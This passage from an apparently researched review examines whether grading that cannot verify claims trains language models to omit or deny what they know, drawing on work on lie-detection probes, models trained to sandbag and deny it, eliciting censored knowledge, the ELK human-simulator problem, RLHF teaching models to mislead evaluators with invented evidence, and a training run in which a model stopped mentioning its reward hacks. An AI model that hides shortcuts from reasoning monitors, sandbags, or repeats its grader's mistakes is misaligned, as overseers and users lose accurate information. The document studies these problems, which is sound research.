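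Neither problem rules out latent knowledge, but both make a probe's score weaker evidence of what a model believes. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned, rather than whether the statement is true. If so, a well-learned misconception could produce internal states much like those for a fact.

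*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tests whether probes detect truth or only what the user expects to hear. The researchers told models to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against the user's expectations. Many lie-detecting probes failed this test. A probe that detects only what the user expects would be a poor way to find true claims that a grader doubts.

### Facts that a model stores but cannot recall

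Models also fail to state facts for reasons unrelated to grading. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia without using the models' internal states. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that led up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer questions about it in both directions and in different wordings. A model might say that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk club but fail to name the band when asked who first played there.

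GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall about a quarter to a third of them without reasoning first. When allowed to reason before answering, reasoning models recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly. A fact that reappears under a better prompt may therefore have been hard to recall, even if the model was never trained to withhold it.

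When a model leaves an obscure fact out of an answer, it is especially hard to tell whether it failed to recall the fact or learned in training to omit it. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited. But it could directly recall only 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages, compared with 84.6% from the most-visited. Graders also reject more true claims about obscure subjects, so training may have taught the model to omit them.

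Asking the model whether a particular claim is true does not settle the matter either. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it. After further training on unrelated material, the models lost the ability to state the fact sooner than the ability to confirm it. So a model that confirms a claim may never have been able to volunteer it.

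Models can also confirm outdated answers. After the researchers replaced an answer with a new one, the models stated the new answer but often confirmed both. Tests of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 on real data, including share prices and basketball scores, showed similar patterns.

### Recognizing an error without correcting it

The wording of a user's request may also lead a model to leave out something it can readily state. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, gave eight models 300 false claims, first alone and then inside routine tasks. The tasks included background, instructions about the output and a request to avoid unsolicited commentary. They counted how often a model corrected a claim presented alone but went along with it inside a task.

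| Model | Corrected alone | Corrected within a task | Share of corrections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% | 82.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.3% | 50.7% | 47.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% | 19.3% |

The other three models lost between 46% and 84% of their corrections. A model that had just corrected a claim clearly had the relevant knowledge, so the wording of the task must have kept it out of the answer. Some of the loss came from following instructions, because the tasks discouraged the comments that a correction would require.

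Chen, Lin and colleagues also examined Qwen3.5-9B's hidden states at the false claim and found them almost identical in both conditions. The model assigned the claim's wording about the same low probability in both. They take this as evidence that the model detects the error either way. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the same words would tend to produce similar hidden states whether or not the model had detected an error.

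In a more direct test, the researchers calculated the average difference between the model's hidden states when it corrected a claim and when it went along with one. Adding this difference to the middle of the network while the model wrote its answer raised its correction rate within tasks from 0% to 58.2%. The models had received no special training for this study, so an experiment on withholding would still need to compare answers to the same request before and after training.

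### Recovering facts that models were trained to deny

To study models that deny what they know, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three such models in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. The first wrote replies that suited a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. The second followed coded instructions but would not reveal them, and the third gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. A smaller model then tried to guess each secret.

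The best methods wrote the start of a reply, or of the user's next message, and let the model continue it. With these methods, the smaller model guessed correctly more than 90% of the time in the gender and coded-instruction settings. Methods that read internal activity helped less. Almost nothing worked when the researchers asked the model directly about the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that particular word. Combining methods or asking for the word in another language worked better.

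These secrets were artificial, but some released models also suppress real knowledge. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Chinese open models that often refuse to answer questions about topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests or answer them falsely, but sometimes answer correctly. They wrote 90 questions and used an uncensored model to produce more than 1,500 facts that good answers could include, which another model verified.

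Fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B on honest answers unrelated to the censored topics produced the largest improvement. Across ten responses to each question, the original model's responses included 26% of the facts, and the fine-tuned model's included 73%. The fine-tuning examples contained none of them, so the facts must already have been in the model.

Two simpler methods also worked well without changing the model. One placed 16 questions with truthful answers before the censored question, and the other had the model continue plain text outside its usual chat format. Both also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Letting the model continue the user's side of the conversation had revealed the artificial secrets, but it made these models less honest than they were with no intervention.

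Some methods may work by disrupting the censorship rather than by encouraging honesty. Unrelated chat examples and fine-tuning on an ordinary chat dataset also made answers more truthful. No method removed all the false answers.

The censored models could also recognize their own false answers. When the researchers told a censored model that its own answer came from another model, it judged the answer almost as accurately as an uncensored model did. Asking the models to confess was less reliable, and Qwen3-VL-8B confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

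These results make it plausible that a grader could train a model to suppress facts that other methods would still recover. But the censorship targeted particular political topics, whether or not anyone could check the facts. Penalizing claims that graders cannot check might suppress knowledge less consistently, or in ways that the same methods would not undo.

### Lie detectors and trained denials

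If probes could reliably tell when a model contradicts its own beliefs, researchers would not need to get it to state the facts. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested whether probes can do this at the UK AI Security Institute. They define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. A model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes the sky is not green. Earlier studies had often not established that their models disbelieved the false statements they made.

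The researchers trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to behave in a certain way, such as deliberately doing badly at mathematics, and to deny it. To check that the models held the hidden belief, they discarded any response whose written reasoning did not clearly show it. For some models, they also checked whether the belief affected new tasks. For instance, a model that believed the user was a woman should choose feminine forms when translating the user's words into French. Versions of one Qwen model acted on their belief about gender in 60% of such tests, and versions of the other did so in 78%.

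The researchers then compared several detectors. The Apollo probe reads hidden states while the model gives its answer. The Did-You-Lie probe reads them while the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. A third detector uses the model's probabilities of answering "yes" and "no" to 50 unrelated questions. The table shows the median results for original models told to lie about trivia and for trained models that denied their behaviour. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, and guessing scores 0.50 on both measures.

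| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to deny | Ranking score, told to lie | Ranking score, trained to deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The ranking score is the chance that a detector rates a lie as more suspicious than an honest answer. For the Apollo probe, it fell less than balanced accuracy did, so the probe still had some useful information, but its threshold, set on ordinary chat, no longer separated lies from honest answers. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 when the researchers produced the gender denials with instructions instead of training, which suggests that training made the denials harder to detect.

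A language model that read the written reasoning achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models. This score is partly an artefact of selection, because the researchers had kept only responses in which the reasoning revealed the belief. Proving that a model believes something it denies is a form of lie detection, so researchers can test detectors only on lies they already have some way to expose. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

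Probes did better on the censored models. On Qwen3-VL-8B, they were about as accurate as asking the model to judge its own answers. These probes were trained on pairs that contained the same statement and differed only in whether the user had asked for accurate or false information.

Omissions are even harder to detect, because a lie detector needs a statement to assess. If a model leaves a true claim out of a biography, nothing in the answer is false. An investigator could ask about the missing fact, but would first have to know that it exists.

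### When nobody has the answer

In every successful recovery, the researchers had another source for the answer, so they could count how many of the recovered claims were right. An encyclopedia could confirm the capitals, a second model verified the facts about censored topics, and Cywiński and colleagues had chosen the secrets themselves.

When nobody can check a claim, the same methods can draw it out of the model but can't show that it is true. Pressing a model to answer can bring out guesses as well as knowledge, as seems to have happened when the Washington team made their model answer questions it had been declining. Without an answer key, nobody could have picked out the correct answers. Repeating the question would not help much, since a model can be consistently wrong.

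Probes have the same problem, because researchers train them on claims whose truth they already know. Applying a probe to an uncheckable claim assumes that the pattern it learned still tracks truth there. The same assumption limits the use of internal signals as a training reward. Researchers can use a high probe score to choose which claims to investigate, but not to confirm that those claims are true.

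Researchers can establish that a model is withholding knowledge when they know the answer independently. They should find that the model states the claim before training, omits it afterwards in response to the same request, and produces it again under other conditions without being given the answer. For claims that nobody can check, no current method reliably distinguishes withheld knowledge from a confident mistake.

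## Could the model learn to say what its grader believes?

A model that leaves out a claim its grader cannot check at least says nothing false. But a model might also earn good marks by working out what the grader believes and saying that, even when it has better information. Researchers have studied this possibility mainly as the problem of "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), which is how to train a model to report things it has worked out that its trainers cannot see. The Alignment Research Center set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021).

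### The diamond and the camera

Their example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. An AI operates the building's machinery while people watch the room through a camera. The AI contains a predictor, which takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the footage that would follow. The AI runs many sequences through the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted footage people would rate best.

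People have to judge by the footage because many of the sequences are too complicated for them to follow. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing a picture of it, the footage looks as good as if the diamond were safe. As with the log files in Lang and colleagues' examples, people see only part of what happened. But to predict that footage correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output of the same network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

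People cannot label the right answer when the tampering is good enough to fool them. The obvious plan is to train the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers the hard ones honestly.

### Two reporters with the same score

Training could produce a direct translator, which converts the predictor's picture of events into an answer. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and compares it with the pedestal's. Training could also produce a human simulator, which uses only the actions and the footage to work out what a person would conclude from them, and reports that conclusion.

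Suppose there are 1,000 training questions, and the reporter earns a point whenever its answer matches the human label. If every label is right, the translator and the simulator both score 1,000, so training favours neither. Now suppose people mislabel ten questions because the thief left a convincing fake. The translator says that the diamond is gone and scores 990, while the simulator repeats the mistake and still scores 1,000. Training then favours the simulator because of those ten questions.

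More generally, let e be the share of questions that people mislabel and the translator answers correctly, and let m be the share on which the simulator mispredicts the label. If the translator makes no errors of its own, it scores 1 − e and the simulator scores 1 − m, so the simulator scores higher whenever m is smaller than e. Leaving doubtful questions out of training reduces e to zero, but a simulator that predicts people's labels perfectly still scores as well as the translator.

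Christiano and colleagues mostly set aside labelling errors and focus on the tie. Support-required grading makes these errors much harder to ignore, because it marks a true claim as wrong whenever the grader cannot tell whether it is true.

### Silence, denial and replacement

What the model gains by abandoning a true claim depends on what the grader makes of missing evidence. Take the claim that Zamfir Arbore was on the staff of *Românul*, and suppose that an accepted claim earns 1, a rejected claim loses 1 and silence earns 0. Three imaginary graders see only Arbore's own Wikipedia page, which does not mention the job:

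- Grader A has no opinion and rejects anything the page does not confirm.
- Grader B assumes that the page would mention any newspaper job he really had, as Min and colleagues assumed about Julia Faye's film role.
- Grader C believes, wrongly, that Arbore worked only for a rival newspaper.

| What the model writes | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| He worked for *Românul* (true) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
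| Nothing about the job (omitted) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| He did not work for *Românul* (denied) | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| He worked for the rival newspaper (replaced) | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The model's best policy with grader A is to stay silent, while grader B rewards a denial. Grader C rewards a denial and a replacement equally, but only the replacement would answer a user who had asked which newspaper employed Arbore.

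A grader that recognizes when it doesn't know whether a claim is true therefore trains a model to leave the claim out, even if it penalizes claims it can't decide. The human simulator gains an advantage when the grader guesses instead, as a hurried rater or an LLM judge working from memory may do. This is also worse for the reader, because a confident statement about the wrong newspaper gives no sign that anything is missing, while a short biography may at least look incomplete. Asking the same grader to check the answer again would not help, since the answer matches the grader's mistake.

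A model can say what its grader believes on new questions only if it can predict the grader's opinions. Memorizing which wrong answers earned a reward, as Yue and Vance's models did, helps only on questions the model has already seen.

### Attempts to separate the two reporters

Christiano and colleagues test training methods with a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" describes a situation in which it could fail. Any plausible failure defeats the method, however unlikely, because they want one that works in the worst case. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method might fail, but not how often it would.

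One idea is to have a trusted person operate the vault, tamper with the camera in ways that fool the observers, and then label what really happened. A reporter that predicts the observers' beliefs would then lose points. But a reporter could instead predict what an extremely careful person would conclude after considering every trick that people know. That reporter would score perfectly in training and still miss tampering that relied on physics nobody understands. Similarly, hiring experts to grade obscure claims might teach a model to predict what the experts believe.

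Other proposals depend on how the reporter works as well as what it answers. The simplest is to penalize complexity, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world, while a translator only needs a way to find each human concept inside the predictor. The penalty can fail when the predictor is very large. If the predictor describes a room in terms of atoms or fields, working out how many people are in the room may require a long and complex translation. The simulator does not become more complex as the predictor grows, so at some size it becomes the simpler of the two.

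Penalizing computation time looks more promising. The simulator has to reconstruct a person's view of the whole scene to answer even one question, whereas the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. The translator loses this advantage if the human reasoning required in training is fairly easy, because the simulator's computation time then stays fixed while the translator's grows with the size of the predictor it has to search. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample less damaging than the earlier ones. They think cleverly chosen training questions might make simulation slow enough for the penalty to favor the translator.

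"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalizing a reporter for relying on what the predictor computes late, such as the final footage. A translator can answer as soon as the predictor has determined where the diamond is. But sometimes the predictor determines what people will believe earlier than that. Suppose a thief disables the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is disabled, people are certain to think the diamond is safe, but whether it will be stolen is not yet settled. A reporter that says what people will believe can answer "safe" at that point, before a translator could answer.

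The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for new ideas. *ELK prize results* (2022) reports that it received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000 for 56 of them, as 32 prizes and 24 honorable mentions. One group of proposals tried to detect a human simulator by testing whether a second model could use its internal activity to predict human behaviour. This should be possible because a human simulator must contain information about how people think. Developers could then penalize any reporter that makes such predictions easy.

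The counterexample is a simulator that gives the same answers but has such scrambled workings that extracting its model of human beliefs would be harder than building one from scratch. If simulation is much easier than translation, even the scrambled simulator could be simpler and faster than an honest reporter, so the penalty would not remove it. The centre gave ideas of this kind honorable mentions rather than full prizes.

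Several of these counterexamples depend on simulation being easier than translation. Simulation might be easier for a language model, because its initial training already consists of predicting what people write. Translation might be easy too, since such a model acquired much of its information in human language. Christiano and colleagues worried that as models grow, it will become less clear whether they are expressing their own beliefs or predicting what a person would say.

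### Might ordinary training produce honesty anyway?

Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly. The predictor already has to understand the situation, so the most natural way for the reporter to answer may be to describe what the predictor has understood. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) connects this hope to evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple rules first. If "say what is true" is a simpler rule than one that also reproduces the grader's mistakes, a model may learn to say what is true.

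Harris and colleagues cite 2023 experiments in which Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. The strong models corrected some of the weak models' errors, but not all. Harris and colleagues expect models to copy the systematic errors, since a simple rule such as "agree with the user" can account for many wrong labels at once. The same reasoning would apply to a grader that doubts every claim about an obscure subject.

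*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) argues that no amount of correct feedback can guarantee honesty. It describes an AI that answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers have the same report, so they can mark answers about rainfall but not about sunshine, which nobody measured. Suppose the wind gauge jams and the AI finds out. If the developers mark its answers against the report, it scores highest by saying "no wind". If they mark them against a second weather station, it does better by estimating the wind from the other measurements.

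Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method cannot distinguish between agents that all earn the highest possible reward, it may produce one that simulates the evaluation instead of an honest one. This holds even if every evaluation in training is correct. The theorem shows that such a method cannot guarantee an honest agent, but it does not estimate how likely the bad outcome is. It also covers only methods that depend on behaviour alone, so it does not apply to proposals that examine a reporter's internal workings.

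Harris and colleagues tested a way to use a flawed grader without teaching the model the grader's flaws. They told a small Qwen model how suggestible its evaluator was, then had it judge a user's answers to one-digit additions. When the user was wrong, saying so earned 1 point and agreeing earned s points. The value of s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and was higher for more suggestible evaluators. If s averages 1, always agreeing earns as much on average as being honest, much like the tie between the two reporters.

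Training without this information left the rate of false agreement at 47.9%, almost the same as the untrained model's 47.4%. With the information, the model could learn to agree with suggestible evaluators and correct strict ones. When the researchers then told the model that its evaluator was not suggestible at all, a setting absent from training, false agreement averaged 21.6% across nine runs. In three of those runs, the model failed to learn the distinction and remained sycophantic.

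The method worked here because the researchers had set the evaluator's weakness themselves and could describe it exactly. A developer grading obscure biographies could tell the model that the grader had seen only ten search snippets, but would not know which verdicts were wrong. The model may also have learned only to predict what a stricter evaluator would reward. For sums, that would be the true answer, but it might not be for claims that no evaluator could check.

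### Training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human feedback teaches models to mislead people. They trained two models with about 7 billion parameters, both small and old by current standards. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The programming model was rewarded for code that passed the two simplest tests of each problem, because a pilot study had found that human evaluators mostly ran a few simple tests of their own.

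Then 35 people had three minutes to judge each story answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. After training, people approved of the story answers 6 to 9 percentage points more often and of the programs 14 points more often, but the answers and programs were hardly any more correct. The share of wrong story answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% when the model was trained with a reward model built for the task, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points. Wen and colleagues report that the trained story model defended wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence.

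Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original paper's code. During training, the code cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's judgment, 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the stories, so they could reward an argument for sounding convincing but could not check it. Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that limited information was a deliberate part of the design, but the original paper does not mention this.

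Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment with a newer model, full stories and a reward model that could process them. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. They tested only one of the two reward models used for the stories, and they did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model. They still accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the original results show how strong it is in ordinary training.

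The flaw makes the original story experiment more relevant to uncheckable claims in one respect, because a reward model without the story cannot check claims about it. But the model being trained usually could not know the answer either, so the experiment does not show a model suppressing something it knew. Chandna and colleagues also ran their newer model with the shortened stories and the uninformed reward model. Its accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as the reward rose, so in that run the uninformed grader did not teach the model to give either right answers or wrong ones.

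Wen and colleagues' programming result has fewer known problems, although about a third of the problem descriptions there were also cut off during training. In both tasks, the trained models made wrong outputs look right. None of the measurements tested whether a model would replace a true answer it knew with the evaluator's mistaken one.

### A penalty on mentioning shortcuts

More recent evidence comes from a Google training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). A penalty for reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high grade without doing the task as intended, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model could therefore avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them.

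Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted on the forum LessWrong in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes the run, which was small and did not contribute to any released model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

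So the model still mentioned most of its hacks, and the 61% drop in hacking terms overstates how many it stopped mentioning. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the associated features, then by the end there were about four times as many hacks it didn't mention, but only about 10% fewer that it did. The model probably also wrote less about the hacks it still mentioned. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

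The case resembles the penalty on uncheckable claims in that a grade discouraged true statements, and the model made them less often without changing what they described. However, these statements were about the model's own conduct, and they were penalized because they revealed a shortcut, not because the grader lacked evidence for them. They also appeared in the model's reasoning rather than in an answer meant to inform someone. The model learned to leave something out, but the run provides no evidence that it replaced a true belief with one the grader held.

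## Would a different scoring rule remove the problem?

A developer who cannot get a better grader can still change the score assigned to each verdict. Researchers have proposed several scoring rules, mostly to stop models from guessing.

### Credit for saying "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give "I don't know" the same mark as a wrong answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for it. A model that guesses when unsure therefore outscores an otherwise identical model that says "I don't know". They propose stating the marking scheme in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above t.

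*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) calls questions "open rubric" if they state how errors and abstentions are scored. In its example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini because it answers almost everything, even though more than three quarters of its answers are wrong. With an open rubric, GPT-5-mini scores higher.

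Kalai and colleagues want to change how developers test models, but the same scores can also be used as training rewards. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a mistake with a reward that treats abstentions as mistakes. The table shows averages for Llama-3.1-8B over four sets of questions, answered first from memory and then with retrieved documents.

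| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory: none | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| From memory: two marks | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| From memory: three marks | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| With documents: none | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| With documents: two marks | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| With documents: three marks | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

With documents, the third mark removed 29 wrong answers and about 8 right ones per hundred questions. Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, so the figure of 8 overstates how much knowledge the model stopped sharing.

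Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, varied the penalty for wrong answers in a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained a small Qwen model on puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty, about 15% of its answers were wrong and it almost never abstained. Penalties of 1, 2 and 5 cut wrong answers below 2%, and the model abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. At a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything, even though the puzzles have exact solutions and the grader never rejected a correct answer.

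The best setting also depends on the model. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on medical exam questions, scoring mistakes −1 and varying the reward for "I don't know". As that reward rose from −0.5 to 0.3, the 2-billion-parameter model went from never abstaining to always abstaining. At 0.3, the 4-billion-parameter model abstained on 41% of questions. It gave 22 fewer wrong answers and about 20 fewer right ones per hundred questions than its untrained version, which had no option to abstain. They tested on only about 100 questions, so the figures are rough.

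A developer might prefer one model that adapts to whatever threshold the user sets. Earlier attempts to train such a model failed, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) traces the failure partly to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. If a group contains two right answers and two wrong ones, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the penalty for a mistake is 1 point or 9. The size of the penalty affects the advantages only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare. The paper's method drops the division and scales down the largest penalties to keep training stable.

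As the threshold in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, the 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to about 49%. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested. A user can also set the threshold to zero, so that mistakes carry no penalty and answering is worthwhile if there is any chance of being right. In principle, that setting would bring back true answers that a strict grader usually rejects, along with many guesses.

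### The grader behind the threshold

All these training experiments used questions with known answers. If the grader rejects some true answers, t becomes the confidence the model needs that the grader will accept its answer. The reward may then train a model to withhold an answer it is certain of, even though its instructions are to give it, as happened to Yue and Vance's models with the NQ-open answer key.

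The developer could compensate by giving less credit for "I don't know". At the strictest setting, Yue and Vance's main judge accepted 44% of Llama's true answers and 2% of its false ones. If an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one 0, a model that is 75% sure earns 0.75 × 0.44 + 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.335 on average by answering. Lowering the credit for "I don't know" from 0.75 to 0.335 would restore 75% as the confidence above which answering scores better. But the strict judges accepted as few as 13% of the right answers about capitals of former states. At that rate, a model certain of its answer would earn 0.13 on average by giving it and 0.335 by declining. A credit low enough to get the model to give those answers would encourage guessing on all other questions.

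### Stating a confidence

A model could also make the claim and attach a probability to it. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward for this,

R = z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 if the grader accepts the answer and 0 if it does not, and c is the model's stated confidence. The squared part is the Brier score, which *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) gives as the standard example of a strictly proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, the model does best on average only by stating the probability it actually assigns to the outcome.

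Suppose a model thinks the grader will accept its answer with probability 0.7. If it states 0.7, the average penalty from the squared part is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. That penalty rises to 0.25 if the model states 0.5, and to 0.30 if it claims certainty.

The rule also discourages giving every answer the same confidence. As *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) points out, a model that always says 60% and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the other half. Its average Brier penalty is 0.24 if it always says 60%, and 0.15 if it gives the true rate for each half.

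Scoring the model's stated confidence has an advantage over a fixed penalty when the grader often rejects a claim. If the grader accepts the claim with probability q and the model states q, the average reward is q². A true claim that the grader accepts 30% of the time then earns 0.09 on average, whereas a fixed penalty of 1 would give it −0.4. If silence earns 0, the model does better to include the claim when its confidence is scored.

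But z records the grader's verdict. A model that is certain of the claim therefore scores highest by stating 30% confidence, and the reader sees a true claim presented as probably false. A developer who knew the grader's error rates for that kind of claim could convert the 30% back into the model's own belief. Using only an average rate would make the conversion wrong for the subjects where the grader is weakest.

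*Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) finds proper scoring rules useful when verification is noisy, because under penalties even a truthful agent can fall short by bad luck. Such rules help with errors that average out, but a grader that doubts most true claims about a subject repeats the same error, which does not average out.

Models could exploit this reward too. An invented detail with a 5% chance of acceptance still earns slightly more than leaving it out, so a model could fill its answers with guesses that it labels as doubtful. If the grader holds a mistaken belief, a model that repeats it with 90% confidence might earn 0.81, compared with 0.09 for stating the truth.

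### A separate verdict for undecided claims

The grader could instead give undecided claims a separate verdict. The developer then has to choose between scoring these claims zero and leaving them out of training, and the two have different effects under GRPO.

The procedure still compares a score of 0 with the other scores in the group. If three attempts score 1 for confirmed claims and a fourth scores 0 for an undecided one, the fourth has an advantage of −1.73, the same as a refuted claim scored 0 would get. If the other three score −1 for refuted claims, the same undecided claim has an advantage of +1.73. Whether training encourages an undecided claim therefore depends on what the model wrote in its other attempts.

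Leaving the undecided attempt out prevents this accident, but it does not fully protect the claim. Suppose two attempts state an undecided claim, a third says "I don't know" and scores 0, and a fourth makes a refuted claim and scores −1. If the developer drops the first two, the abstention has the higher score of the remaining two, so training makes it more likely. Because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, the undecided claim may become less likely as a result. Dropping the whole question whenever an undecided claim appears would avoid this, but the model would get no training on the questions where it most needs to learn caution.

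Either choice lets through invented claims that the grader can neither confirm nor refute, so readers need some warning. A program could run the grader on the finished answer and mark such claims, along with any true ones it cannot settle, "no source found". That label is accurate whether or not the claim is true, and the model cannot add or remove it. The program would have to check every answer that users receive, which would be slow with graders that take over a minute and a half per answer.

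Training the model to add the label itself would take less work, but the result would depend on how the label is rewarded. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied rewards for verdicts that nobody checks. In one task, a model reads a short program and either calls it correct or calls it buggy and gives an input on which it fails. Running the program on that input can confirm a bug, but no test can prove a program correct, so the model is rewarded for answering "correct" without any check on that answer.

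Let b be the reward for answering "correct", r the reward for a confirmed bug, and p the model's success rate when it tries to show one. The simplest prediction is that the model keeps reporting bugs if pr is greater than b, and otherwise learns to call buggy programs correct. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on two code models, on logic problems and on school mathematics, where "I don't know" was the unchecked verdict. No run with pr above b ended with the model giving up on honest attempts. Runs with pr below b tended to end that way unless p rose quickly enough. Rewarding bugs too heavily also did harm. With pr at three times b, the two code models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct.

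The tests did not include an "undecided" label, but the same comparison applies. If the grader confirms 30% of a model's true claims and gives 1 point for each, a bonus above 0.3 points for writing "undecided" would make the label score higher on average than a true claim, so a score of zero for the label is safer.

Scoring undecided claims at zero would still let a model avoid penalties by being vague. A model that is unsure whether an architect won a prize in 1931 risks a penalty if it names the prize, but not if it writes that the architect "earned recognition in the early 1930s", which no source could contradict. The Meta reward's detail term favours longer answers when the grader finds their claims supported. A developer who extended that bonus to undecided claims would reward models for adding vague ones.

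### Auditing a sample

A developer may be able to afford a reliable check on some verdicts, though not on all of them. Suppose an expert audits each verdict with probability ρ. Unaudited claims keep the grader's mark g. For an audited claim with true mark z, the reward becomes

g + (z − g)/ρ.

With an audit probability of ρ = 0.1, a true claim that the grader rejected scores 10 if it is audited and 0 otherwise. Its average score is therefore 1, the correct score for a true claim, because the higher score makes each audited claim also count for the unaudited ones.

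The correction makes training erratic because it arrives rarely and in large amounts. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also interferes with it. If one attempt in a group of eight earns 10 and the rest earn 0, that attempt's advantage should be 8.75, but the division cuts it to about 2.6. The correction then no longer balances the errors it was meant to offset, so a developer would have to drop the division, as He and colleagues did for another reason.

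Moya and colleagues use audits differently. Their method finds the change to the model that would make the audited wrong answers less likely, removes any part of it that would slow the rise in accepted answers, and adds the rest to ordinary training. They tested it on the digit task in which the grader read only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so the grader accepted answers copied from the hint. After ordinary training, 2.2% of answers were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised this to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

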